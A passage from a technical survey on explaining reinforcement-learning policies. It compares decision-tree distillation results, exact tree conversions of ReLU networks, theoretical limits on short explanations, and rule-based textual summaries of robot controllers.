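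| Half-cheetah | 17 | VIPER | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Toy Pong has a ball, a paddle and walls but no opponent. Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables, according to Kohler and colleagues.

The Atari Pong network takes the screen image as input, whereas the tree takes seven variables that describe the movement of the ball and the player's paddle. Someone had to choose those variables and write a program to extract them from the image. The tree's 769 nodes don't include that program, and they don't show how the network gets from pixels to positions.

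Half-cheetah is hard to compare with the other tasks because its policy sets the force at each joint instead of choosing from a short list of actions. A leaf usually holds one fixed set of forces. If the network increases a force smoothly as a leg swings back, the tree has to approximate the increase in steps, each with its own leaf. Some of the 9,757 nodes probably result from this approximation rather than from a complicated running strategy.

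The required return matters a great deal too. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached various average scores in Atari Pong, where 21 is perfect and 0 means the players are evenly matched:

| Average return | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's tree had to be six times as large to gain the last point. A tree with 31 nodes played an even game, but a smaller one might do the same, since 31 nodes is the size of a full tree of depth 4, the lowest depth limit in the experiment.

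VIPER's tree is small partly because it describes less of what the Pong network does, so we can't conclude that it explains the network ten times as concisely as DAgger's. Describing less is sensible if the tree is going to replace the network, but someone who wants to know how the network moves its paddle while the ball is far away might learn more from DAgger's larger tree. Bastani and colleagues compare the trees by return, not fidelity, so we can't tell how much of the network's behaviour either one gets wrong.

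### Trees for machines to check

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, and thousands of nodes are acceptable for that. One test calculates how far the state variables can shift before the policy changes its action. It took under 3 seconds per state on the 769-node Pong tree and 36 to 40 seconds on the DAgger tree. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks directly, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

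The 31-node tree for toy Pong played perfectly in 50 episodes, but an automatic solver found that it could still lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss. The researchers studied this example by hand, found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top to correct it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses the toy game. People had to read the tree to repair it, which would have been harder with 769 nodes.

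Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used trees of a similar size for the same purpose in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Their policies control drones that move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other coded messages and try to reach three targets. Each drone can stay put or move in one of four directions. For a team of five, the researchers fitted a tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded decisions.

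The trees had a fidelity of 91.2 percent with a depth limit of 10, 97.9 percent with a limit of 15, and 98.3 percent with a limit of 20. Raising the limit from 15 to 20 increased the internal nodes per drone from about 1,800 to about 4,200, so the last 0.4 percentage points of fidelity more than doubled the size of the tree, much as the last point of return did in Pong. If we also count leaves, as in the VIPER figures, each drone's tree has about 3,600 nodes with a limit of 15 and 8,400 with a limit of 20.

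Depth alone is a poor guide to a tree's total size. Most branches of the depth-20 tree end early, so it has far fewer than the million questions its depth limit allows.

As in Pong, the result depended on variables that people had designed. Each drone observes 14 numbers, such as its position and velocity. Trees built on those numbers reached a fidelity of only 78.2 percent at depth 15. Farooq and Iqbal then gave the fitting algorithm 50 features, including the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range, and fidelity rose to 97.9 percent. An ordinary tree compares one variable with one cutoff at a time. If distance is a variable, the tree can test whether the target is less than 3 squares away with one comparison, but if it has only coordinates, it has to approximate a circle with rectangles.

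In the same experiment, the tree became slightly deeper and less accurate when the method was applied to a larger team of drones. The tree for three drones needed a depth of 12 to reach 98.2 percent fidelity, while the tree for seven reached only 96.8 percent at a depth of 15. Each drone in a larger team has more neighbours and messages to respond to.

At 97.9 percent fidelity, a drone's tree would disagree with its network on 2.1 percent of steps, or about 4.2 times in an episode of the maximum 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound on the network's probability of collision by adding this number to the tree's probability. The bound comes to about 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1, so they ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2 percent of episodes, close to the 0.3 percent calculated from the trees.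 The networks reached all three targets in 48.2 percent of episodes, compared with 43.8 percent calculated from the trees. Most disagreements occurred where drones were crowded together, but few occurred when a collision was close.

For auditing, Farooq and Iqbal suggest following the paths to collision-prone leaves and extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes, since they don't expect anyone to read a whole tree. These subtrees are about as large as the animal trees that people could use in the experiments by Piltaver and colleagues. An inspector worried about collisions could read them, but they wouldn't help anyone find a failure that nobody had thought to look for. *MAVIPER*, whose trees were meant for people, limited their depth to 6, which allows at most 127 nodes.

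### When the tree has to stay small

If an experimenter limits the size of the tree, a harder task produces a worse explanation rather than a larger one. The largest study of surrogate policies, by Kohler and colleagues, is therefore hard to use as evidence of growth. They distilled about 40,000 policies but limited their trees to sizes ranging from 4 to 128 nodes, and even the highest limit was far below the size of the 769-node tree for Pong.

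Kohler and colleagues rewrite every surrogate as step-by-step Python, which they call "unfolding", to keep their comparison of time and program size fair. Neural network software usually performs many multiplications at once, which a person working through the network by hand couldn't do.

State dimension had an 81 percent share of the predictive weight for time per decision, but the analysis pooled trees with linear models and small neural networks. Part of that share is arithmetic, because a linear model multiplies every state variable by a weight for each action. It needs nine times as many multiplications per action for the 180-variable version of Seaquest as for the 20-variable version of Pong, however simple the best strategy may be. A tree can ignore most of the variables, and with at most 128 nodes it can't become much slower to follow.

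Every surrogate failed on Seaquest, so none of the small trees in the study was good enough, but we can't tell from this how large an adequate tree would be. It might need 500 nodes or 500,000. The distillation may also have gone wrong for some other reason, such as too few examples of rare situations.

Other studies report a similar loss of performance. *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a way to learn policies as short programs, uses VIPER as a comparison. VIPER's tree matched the network on cart-pole, but on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, it scored 164.33 against the network's 283.11. On DoorKey, in which the agent fetches a key to open a door, it scored 0.55 against 0.97.

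In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed trees up to 1,024 leaves before pruning. On half-cheetah, their tree scored 5,023 and the network scored 8,898, a gap they attribute to the limit on leaves. But on LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and the network only 149. A tree can apparently leave out some of a weak network's mistakes, so comparing it only with the network doesn't measure how well it performs the task.

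Their half-cheetah tree has 1,024 leaves, and so at most 2,047 nodes, yet it earned more reward than both VIPER's 9,757-node tree and the network VIPER copied. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it does show that 9,757 nodes should not be taken as the minimum for running at that speed. Published sizes are the sizes that particular methods produced, and showing that no smaller tree could perform as well requires a proof.

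A high limit can also make it look as if a policy needs a larger tree than it does. Ringer and Tokic found that the cart-pole tree grew well beyond the size it needed when allowed to, because CART keeps adding questions as long as they help it reproduce the recorded actions, whether or not those actions affect the return. On mountain car, where a weak car must get out of a valley, the tree stopped at 340 leaves even when the limit was 2,048.

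### Hard tasks and simple behaviour

A policy for mountain car can need a much larger tree than one for cart-pole, even though mountain car has fewer state variables (only the car's position and velocity). In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary trees needed a depth of at least 7 to match their network's return on mountain car. At that depth, the tree had 165 questions, compared with one in VIPER's cart-pole tree.

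The task itself is fairly simple. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. A rule with one question is enough for this: if the car is moving right, push right, and otherwise push left. The 165 questions describe how one particular network drives, including any quirks from its training, as copied by one particular method. An explanation of a policy can therefore be much longer than an explanation of how to solve the task. Replacing the 165 questions with the one-question rule would give a readable controller, but it would no longer explain the network.

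A small tree can be enough when a policy behaves simply, even in a complicated environment. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid. The network has two layers of 256 neurons and chooses from 219 ways of switching the grid's connections. They copied it with a tree limited to 100 leaves, or 199 nodes. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. A forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, did no better than the single tree.

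Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network used two of the 219 actions far more than the rest. One leaf of the tree covers 89.6 percent of the samples. The tree mostly has to identify when to make one of two switches, which takes few splits.

This tree is less impressive as an explanation of the network. Its choice matched the network's preferred action in only 78.3 percent of test states. It also relied mainly on how the grid was connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily the power lines were loaded. An operator who read the tree would learn a good way to run the simulated grid but could get the wrong idea of what the network responds to.

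*ReShap* includes an even simpler case. Some of its networks play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. With one of the three training algorithms, the recorded episodes for both games contained only a single action. A tree with one leaf would have perfect fidelity on those recordings. It would describe what the network did without explaining how to play the game.

### Does a larger network need a larger tree?

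None of these comparisons isolates the effect of network size. VIPER's tree had 3 nodes for cart-pole and 769 for Atari Pong, but the two tasks also differed in the number of state variables, the difficulty and the network used.

Network size clearly matters if the tree has to reproduce the network's calculation exactly. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) describes how to do this for networks built from ReLUs, common units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Each question in the tree asks whether one unit is active. Once we know which units are active, the rest of the calculation is a simple weighted sum, and the leaf carries it out. With *d* units in a single middle layer, the complete tree has

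$$2^{d+1} - 1$$

nodes. Two units give 7 nodes. The 64-unit cart-pole network from the start of this report would give about 3.7 × 10^19, even if it had learned nothing more than to push in the direction the pole is tipping.

Most of those branches would be empty, because no state could produce that combination of active units. Each unit divides the four-dimensional state space with a flat cut, and 64 such cuts can make at most 679,121 pieces, so the tree would have at most that many leaves once the empty branches were removed. Doubling the network to 128 units raises the maximum to about 11 million, so the exact tree can become about sixteen times as large with no change in the task.

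*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) also converts ReLU networks into trees with 100 percent fidelity, layer by layer. The questions in these exact trees are harder to read than VIPER's. A question may be whether a weighted sum of all four state variables is above zero, rather than whether the pole is tipping right.

Distilled trees don't have to grow this way, because they copy the network's actions and not its calculation. The study by Cohan and colleagues comes closest to a test with the task held fixed. It didn't distill any trees, but it found that larger networks had more linear regions along the agent's path. However, most of those regions existed before training, which increased the number of crossings along the final path by only about 50 percent. The count mostly reflects how the network was built, so it's weak evidence that larger networks behave in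 more complicated ways.

Dahlin and colleagues distilled trees of different depths, but from only one network per task. Their cart-pole network had 38,531 parameters and their mountain-car network had 1,419. The larger network still needed only a small tree, which fits the view that parameter count has little effect on tree size. But the tasks also differed, so this comparison can't settle the question.

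No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether larger networks need larger trees. A researcher would need to train networks of several sizes on one task, distill each without a tight limit on tree size, and compare the smallest trees that keep the same share of their network's return. The 18 network shapes that Cohan and colleagues used would be a good starting point. But returns in their half-cheetah runs ranged from about 2,600 to 5,000, so the researcher would first have to match the networks by return. Otherwise, a larger tree might only mean that the larger network had learned to run faster.

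## Does every policy have a short and faithful explanation?

Only a proof can show that a policy has no smaller tree than the one a method found, and for some policies that proof takes a few lines. Some policies need an enormous tree but can be described by a small graph or a single sentence, while others have no short description in any language.

### The longer queue

Suppose a controller at a crossroads gives the green light to the north–south road if more cars are waiting there, and otherwise to the east–west road. Let x be the number of cars on the north–south road and y the number on the east–west road, each from 1 to n. The rule "x is greater than y" explains the policy completely.

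If a decision tree tests only x or y in each question, every leaf covers a rectangle on the n-by-n grid of states. The boundary between the two actions runs diagonally, and it takes many rectangles to follow it. Consider the n states with equal queues, such as (3, 3), and the n − 1 states in which the north–south queue is one car longer, such as (4, 3). No two of these states can share a leaf:

- A rectangle that contains (3, 3) and (5, 5) also contains (5, 3), where the controller acts differently.
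- A rectangle that contains (4, 3) and (6, 5) also contains (4, 5), where it again acts differently.
- A state with equal queues and a state with a longer north–south queue always lead to different actions.

The tree therefore needs at least 2n − 1 leaves. With n = 20, that is 39 leaves, or 77 nodes. A tree of this size exists, and we can arrange it so that no decision takes more than seven questions. If the queues can reach 1,000 cars, the tree needs 1,999 leaves, although the rule is the same.

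If the tree can test x − y, it needs only one test for any n. Farooq and Iqbal's trees for drones improved for a similar reason when they could test the distance to a target instead of only coordinates.

New tests have to add to the explanation's length, though, or the problem becomes trivial. We could define a predicate Z as "the policy gives the north–south road a green light" and explain the controller with the single test "Is Z true?" This tree is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. A test shortens an explanation only if the reader already understands it or can learn it easily. Most people understand the difference between two queue lengths, but few would understand a weighted sum of 17 joint angles and speeds.

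### Twenty switches

Suppose a machine has n switches, and its controller starts the motor if an odd number of them are on. Whether that number is odd or even is called the parity of the n bits. Flipping any one switch changes the action, so the path to each leaf of a decision tree must check all n switches. Each leaf therefore covers a single state, and the tree needs 2^n leaves.

Text built from "and" and "or" has the same problem. It might begin, "Start the motor if switch 1 is on and all the others are off, or if..." Each clause has to mention every switch, so it covers only one state. The text therefore needs a clause for each of the 2^(n−1) odd states, and no simplification algorithm can shorten it.

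A graph is much smaller because its paths can rejoin. If we check the switches one by one, we only have to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. An ordered decision diagram works this way. *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication* (Qin, 2026) defines it as a DAG that tests the variables in a fixed order and ends at one of two final nodes, one for each answer. We keep the diagram small by merging identical parts and removing any test whose two outcomes lead to the same node. For parity, the diagram needs one node for the first switch, two for each later switch and two final nodes, for a total of 2n + 1.

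These are the smallest possible sizes for 20 switches:

| Form of explanation | Size |
|---|---|
| Tree that checks one switch at a time | 1,048,576 leaves |
| And/or text | 524,288 clauses of 20 conditions each |
| Ordered decision diagram | 41 nodes |
| Tree that can test whether more than k switches are on | 21 leaves |
| Tree that can test whether the number is odd | 2 leaves |

A small neural network can compute this rule. Let s be the number of switches that are on. A single middle layer of 20 ReLUs can produce

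$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-19),$$

which is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. No distillation algorithm, however good, can turn this network into an accurate tree with fewer than a million leaves if the tree has to check one switch at a time.

The size of a decision diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests its inputs. Suppose a controller opens a door if two 10-bit codes match. A diagram needs 32 nodes if it tests the first bit of each code, then the second bit of each, and so on. It needs 3,071 if it tests all of one code before starting on the other, because it must keep a separate path for each of the 1,024 possible values of the first code.

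For multiplication, no order works well. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that a diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes in any order. Qin reports that Philipp Woelfel raised this minimum to 2^(n/2)/61 in 2005. For 20-bit numbers, the new minimum is only 17 nodes, few enough for anyone to read, but for 64-bit numbers it is more than 70 million. The true sizes may be much larger, because the smallest diagrams researchers know how to build grow considerably faster than this minimum. Yet the long multiplication method taught in school fits on a page, because it can repeat a step, which a graph without loops can't do.

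### Rewriting a network as a tree

We can convert a ReLU network with one middle layer into an exact tree that tests which units are active, and the same method works for deeper networks. Once we know which first-layer units are active, the input to each second-layer unit is a weighted sum of the state variables, so the tree can test whether that sum is above zero. We can repeat this for each later layer.

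*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends this method to several other kinds of network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that, for fully connected networks with one output, the tree and the network give the same output for every input.

An exact tree can show precisely how a network goes wrong outside its training range. Aytekin, for example, trained a network to compute x² for numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. It had four hidden units, similar to ReLUs, so the full tree had 2^4 = 16 leaves. Many were impossible to reach. For instance, if x is less than −1.16, it can't fail a later test of whether it is less than 0.32. Removing the impossible branches left five leaves, each with a formula for a straight line. For any x above 1, the network's output is 3.47x − 2.83, so an input of 10 gives about 32 instead of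 100.

Larger networks lose this advantage. Aytekin calls the unpruned tree intractable for a network with 64 units in its first layer. The network is much smaller than the tree because it stores each unit once and uses it for every state, while the tree must repeat the test for a second-layer unit on every branch, usually with different weights. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this compactness to train large trees efficiently, by designing networks in which M units represent a tree with 2^M leaves.

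In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present a faster exact conversion that uses less memory, but the number of nodes still grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they expect the method to have trouble with images. They also acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand because each question mixes many variables. They therefore use the tree to calculate how much each variable contributes to the output. A list of average contributions is short, but a reader can't use it to work out what the policy will do next.

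### How many linear regions does a network have?

After pruning, the exact tree has one leaf for each combination of active units that some state can produce. These combinations correspond closely to the network's linear regions, the parts of the state space where it applies a single linear formula.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) show in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with N units can have at most 2^N linear regions, and that the number it can reach grows exponentially with its depth. They compare each layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. Two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that 0.3 and 0.7 produce the same value and later layers treat them identically. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, can produce a function with 1,024 linear pieces on that interval. A single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces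 on the same interval.

An explanation listing all 1,024 pieces would be very long, but "fold the interval in half ten times" describes the same function. The number of regions determines how long a list of formulas would be, but, like the number of leaves for parity, it doesn't rule out a shorter explanation of another kind.

Networks also rarely come close to the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that with typical random starting weights, the average number of regions in a given volume is at most about

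$$\frac{N^{d}}{d!}$$

for N neurons and d input variables, apart from a constant that multiplies N. The bound holds when there are at least as many neurons as variables, and it doesn't depend on the number of layers. For a network with three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, the formula gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, compared with a ceiling of 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28.

They then tried to make networks produce more regions by training them to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions rose by no more than a small constant factor. When there was too much to memorise, the network failed to learn, even though its number of regions was far below the maximum.

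This finding is less reassuring for policies with many state variables. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions only along lines and across flat planes, because counting becomes slow in higher dimensions. Their formula also grows quickly with the number of state variables. For the half-cheetah's 17 state variables and the largest networks that Cohan and colleagues trained, which had 192 neurons, it gives about 2 × 10^24 regions with its constant set to 1. That is a tiny fraction of 2^192, but still far too many for anyone to read. When there are more state variables than neurons, the bound is 2^N for N neurons, which is no reduction at all.

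### Most policies have no short description

Parity and multiplication each have a short description in some language, but a counting argument shows that no language, however cleverly designed, can describe every policy briefly.

We can store any description, whether text, tree, graph or program, as a string of bits. There are only 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of k bits or fewer, and each can describe at most one policy. A machine with 20 switches has 1,048,576 states. If its controller chooses between two actions in each state, there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies. Descriptions of up to a million bits can cover fewer than one in 2^48,000 of these policies. Almost every policy needs a description nearly as long as a table that lists the action for every state.

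Changing the language makes little difference to how short an explanation can be. Rao (2025) explains in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that a policy's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. A language that gave every policy a short description would therefore need a very long translator.

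Approximation doesn't help much with these policies either. Rao applies a similar count to inexact descriptions and shows that, for almost every policy on 20 switches, any description of up to 180,000 bits is wrong in more than a quarter of the states. Tossing a coin would be wrong in half of them on average.

However, "almost every policy" here means almost every table filled in at random, and nobody trains a controller to follow a random table. A network with few parameters is an exception, because its parameters describe it. The 450 parameters of the cart-pole network take up 14,400 bits if we store each in 32 bits, and a short program can turn them into actions. The network thus has a short and perfectly faithful description, but people can't read it.

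Rao also proves that any explanation simpler than an individual model must give a different output from that model for at least one input. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, they would be the same function and would therefore have the same shortest program.

Complexity in this theorem means the length of the shortest program that computes the policy, which has little to do with the number of parameters. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens enlarged networks without changing their outputs, which left the length of the shortest program unchanged. No general method can calculate this length, so we usually can't tell how far a particular policy is from its simplest exact description. The theorem also guarantees only that an explanation that is too short will disagree with the policy in at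 least one state, and that state might never occur.

Rao then argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The theorem about simpler explanations doesn't prove this, because one error in a million states may well be negligible.

### What does it cost to answer a question?

Someone who can't read a whole model might still be able to ask a computer about it. After the motor starts, for instance, an engineer might ask for the smallest change to the switches that would have kept it off. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are for models with yes-or-no inputs and two possible outputs:

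| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the action? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these conditions guarantee the action? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of conditions that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder |
| How many states that meet these conditions lead to the action? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

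A question is "easy" if the time needed to answer it grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It is "hard" if every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this. The "harder" question would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve the standard hard problems instantly.

For a tree, we can find the smallest change by counting, for each leaf with the other action, how many conditions on its path the current state fails to meet, and taking the lowest count. A network has no list of leaves to check. Barceló and colleagues also show that ReLUs can act as logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. A network can therefore encode a difficult logic puzzle, and answering a question about the network can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

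These results support the common view that trees are easier to interpret than networks, but the time needed to answer a question depends on the size of the model, and converting a network into a tree can make it exponentially larger. For the parity network, answering an easy question about the tree would mean going through a million leaves instead of 20 units. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, since each is easier for one of the questions.

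Barceló and colleagues found some evidence that depth matters too. Under an unproved but plausible assumption, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6 when both have weights of limited precision.

The researchers don't claim that a computer's running time is the right definition of interpretability, and their results concern the worst case and questions about single decisions. A hard question may still be manageable in practice. A laptop can check all 1,048,576 states of 20 switches, but with 200 switches it would need a method that took advantage of some regularity in the network.

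### Even a tree's own path can be too long

Following a tree from its root to a leaf seems to give a ready-made explanation of one decision, but the path can include conditions that don't matter. Suppose a delivery robot uses this tree:

```
Is the battery low?
   ├── yes: return to base
   └── no:  Is the building closing?
              ├── yes: return to base
              └── no:  continue
```

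When the robot returns because the building is closing, its path includes two conditions, that the battery isn't low and that the building is closing. The first condition is redundant, since the robot would also have returned with a low battery. A reader could easily assume that the battery level contributed to the decision.

The redundancy can be much greater. If a machine stops when any of 20 alarms sounds, a tree has to check them one at a time. The path for the last alarm has 20 conditions, 19 of them about silent alarms, even though the last condition alone is enough to stop the machine. No smaller tree avoids this, because any correct tree has to check all 20 alarms.

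Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that even a tree of the smallest possible size can have paths that are arbitrarily longer than necessary. They also found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and from many learning algorithms. In one tree, built by software designed to produce small, interpretable trees, a path had five conditions, but two were enough to determine the prediction. They checked all eight combinations of the other three variables, and the prediction never changed.

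The redundant conditions are easy to remove. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a simple test, which removes one condition from the path and checks every path that leads to a different prediction. If each of those paths still contradicts at least one of the remaining conditions, the removed condition was unnecessary. Repeating the test produces a set from which no more conditions can be removed. This set is never longer than the original path, but it might not be the smallest possible. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is hard even for trees.

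Izza and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't consider trees interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too harsh, because a computer can remove the excess conditions in negligible time. But removing them only shortens explanations of single decisions and leaves the tree as large as before. It can't help with parity, because all 20 conditions on every path are necessary.

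### Approximate explanations and the states that occur

Most of these results assume that an explanation must be right in every possible state. A useful explanation may need to be right only most of the time, or only in the states the agent encounters. It can then be much shorter.

When n = 20, a tree needs 39 leaves to match the crossroads controller in every state. A tree with only nine leaves can put the queue lengths into groups of four (1 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on) and give the north–south road a green light only if its queue is in a higher group. This tree gives the right action in 370 of the 400 states. It is wrong only in some states where the north–south queue is longer by one, two or three cars, and those mistakes probably matter little to the drivers. If the queues at this crossroads always differ by at least four cars, the nine-leaf tree makes no mistakes.

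Parity is much harder to approximate with a small tree. A leaf reached without checking every switch is right in exactly half of the states it covers, so a tree with 1,000 leaves can match the policy in at most 50.05 percent of the possible states. But if no more than one switch is ever on, the tree only has to detect whether any switch is on, and 21 leaves are enough.

An agent usually encounters only a small part of its state space. In cart-pole, a layer of 64 units can create more than 600,000 regions, each with a linear formula, but the network can use at most 500 of these formulas in a 500-step episode. It may use far fewer, because the agent can return to the same region many times. Cohan and colleagues therefore counted distinct regions separately from crossings between regions.

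We can't tell from the theorems whether a particular trained policy is closer to the crossroads or to parity. The networks' failure to memorise random points suggests that training favours fairly regular functions, but a count of linear regions doesn't measure how complicated the actions are. Small trees that earn nearly the full return, such as the 127-node tree for Pong, are more direct evidence, though only for the tasks researchers have tried.

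It is also risky to use an explanation tested only on common states to predict what a policy will do in an unusual one. The 21-leaf tree would have perfect fidelity in every test until two switches were on at once. It would then predict that the motor will start, but the controller will leave it off.

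## Why do textual summaries become long or vague?

Most people find text easier to read than a tree or a graph, but it has the same limits. A summary that covers everything a policy does may need dozens of clauses, and for the parity controller it needs one for every odd state. A short summary usually leaves some conditions out, and a language model that writes one may add plausible-sounding reasons that have nothing to do with the policy.

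### Turning a formula into a sentence

Several text methods build on Autonomous Policy Explanation, which Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017 to let people question a robot's controller. Programmers first choose which of the controller's variables to track and write predicates for them, such as "the battery is low". A user then asks a question that fits one of a few templates, such as "When do you do this?" or "Why didn't you do that?"

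Suppose a delivery robot has three predicates, and someone asks, "When do you return to base?" The software goes through the recorded states, picks out those in which the robot returned, and notes which predicates were true. It finds five combinations:

| Battery low? | Carrying a parcel? | Building closing? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no |
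| no | no | yes |

Turning each row into a clause would give an answer with five clauses of three conditions each. The software shortens it with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a 1950s method for minimising logical formulas. It merges rows that differ in only one column. The top two rows become "battery low and carrying a parcel", because it makes no difference whether the building is closing. The next two become "battery low and not carrying a parcel". These results also differ in only one condition, so they merge into "battery low". The last row merges with the third to give "not carrying a parcel and building closing".

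Shortening any clause further would make it cover a state in which the robot does something else. The algorithm picks the fewest clauses that cover all five rows, and a template puts them into a sentence: "I return to base when the battery is low, or when I'm not carrying a parcel and the building is closing." The answer has three conditions instead of fifteen and is still correct for every combination.

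The same method can answer a "why not" question. If the robot keeps going with a charged battery and a parcel while the building is closing, the software searches for the shortest description that fits this state but none of the five states in the table. The answer is "because the battery isn't low and I'm carrying a parcel".

These answers depend on the programmers' choice of predicates. Suppose the robot also returns whenever the lift is broken, but nobody wrote a predicate for the lift. Some of the recorded returns will happen when the battery is charged, the robot is carrying a parcel and the building is open. The algorithm will add the clause "or when I'm carrying a parcel and the building isn't closing", even though the robot usually doesn't return under those conditions. A missing predicate can make the text wrong as well as incomplete.

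### How the work grows with more predicates

Anyone can merge five rows by hand, but the work grows quickly. A clause can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false or not mention it, so n predicates allow 3^n possible clauses:

| Predicates | Combinations to describe (2^n) | Possible clauses (3^n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 |
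| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 206 trillion |

Quine–McCluskey must find every clause that can't be shortened before it can choose among them. *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014) puts the maximum number of such clauses for n predicates between the order of 3^n/n and 3^n/√n. With 20 predicates, there can be more than 100 million. Choosing the smallest set that covers every state is also a hard problem. Approximate minimisers are faster, but they don't guarantee the shortest text.

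A long computation can produce a short answer. If we gave the delivery robot 17 more predicates that didn't affect when it returns, the algorithm might have to start from 655,360 rows instead of five, but the best answer would still have two clauses.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) ran into this problem in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* when they applied Hayes and Shah's method to teams of robots. Each robot has its own predicates. With six per robot, adding a fourth robot to a team of three raises the total from 18 to 24 and multiplies the number of possible clauses by 729.

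They therefore added a filter that uses knowledge of the task to discard predicates before the minimisation. In one task, a flying robot and several ground robots rescue a victim, put out a fire and remove an obstacle. If someone asks when the flying robot rescues the victim, the filter keeps only the predicates about the victim and only the robots that could take part in the rescue. These are the results for "when" questions:

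| Task | Robots | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 4 clauses, 72 ms | 4 clauses, 1 ms |
| Search and rescue | 4 | no answer in an hour | 6 clauses, 31 ms |
| Search and rescue | 5 | no answer in an hour | 10 clauses, 74 ms |
| Warehouse deliveries | 4 | 12 clauses, 3.3 s | 5 clauses, 83 ms |
| Warehouse deliveries | 19 | no answer in an hour | 7 clauses, 3.9 s |
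| Gathering food | 4 | 10 clauses, 3.6 s | 2 clauses, 1 ms |
| Gathering food | 9 | no answer in an hour | 2 clauses, 200 ms |

The filter solves the computing problem in these cases and often shortens the text. But the search-and-rescue answers still grow from 4 clauses to 10 as the team grows from three robots to five.

The filtered text was also much more useful. When Boggess and colleagues asked 116 people what the robots would do, participants answered an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. Length is only part of the reason. According to one unfiltered explanation, the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot doesn't detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and that ground robot doesn't detect the obstacle. This explanation includes two irrelevant details and omits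 that a rescue takes two robots. The filtered text included this fact because the researchers had supplied it.

The filter is risky if the policy has learned something unexpected. If the robots really did delay rescues whenever they saw a fire, a filter that treats the fire as irrelevant would hide that pattern. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which covers robots that each follow their own policy, still uses domain knowledge to select the relevant features. It reports compact summaries even with many agents and tasks, and its explanations improved people's performance without slowing them down.

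### What a shorter summary leaves out

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared Hayes and Shah's method with a new one that doesn't try to cover every state. They tested the methods on trained networks for cart-pole, mountain car and LunarLander, and on a policy that tilts the antennas of seven simulated mobile-phone base stations. They recorded at least 10,000 steps of each policy and, for the main comparison, labelled every variable "low" or "high".

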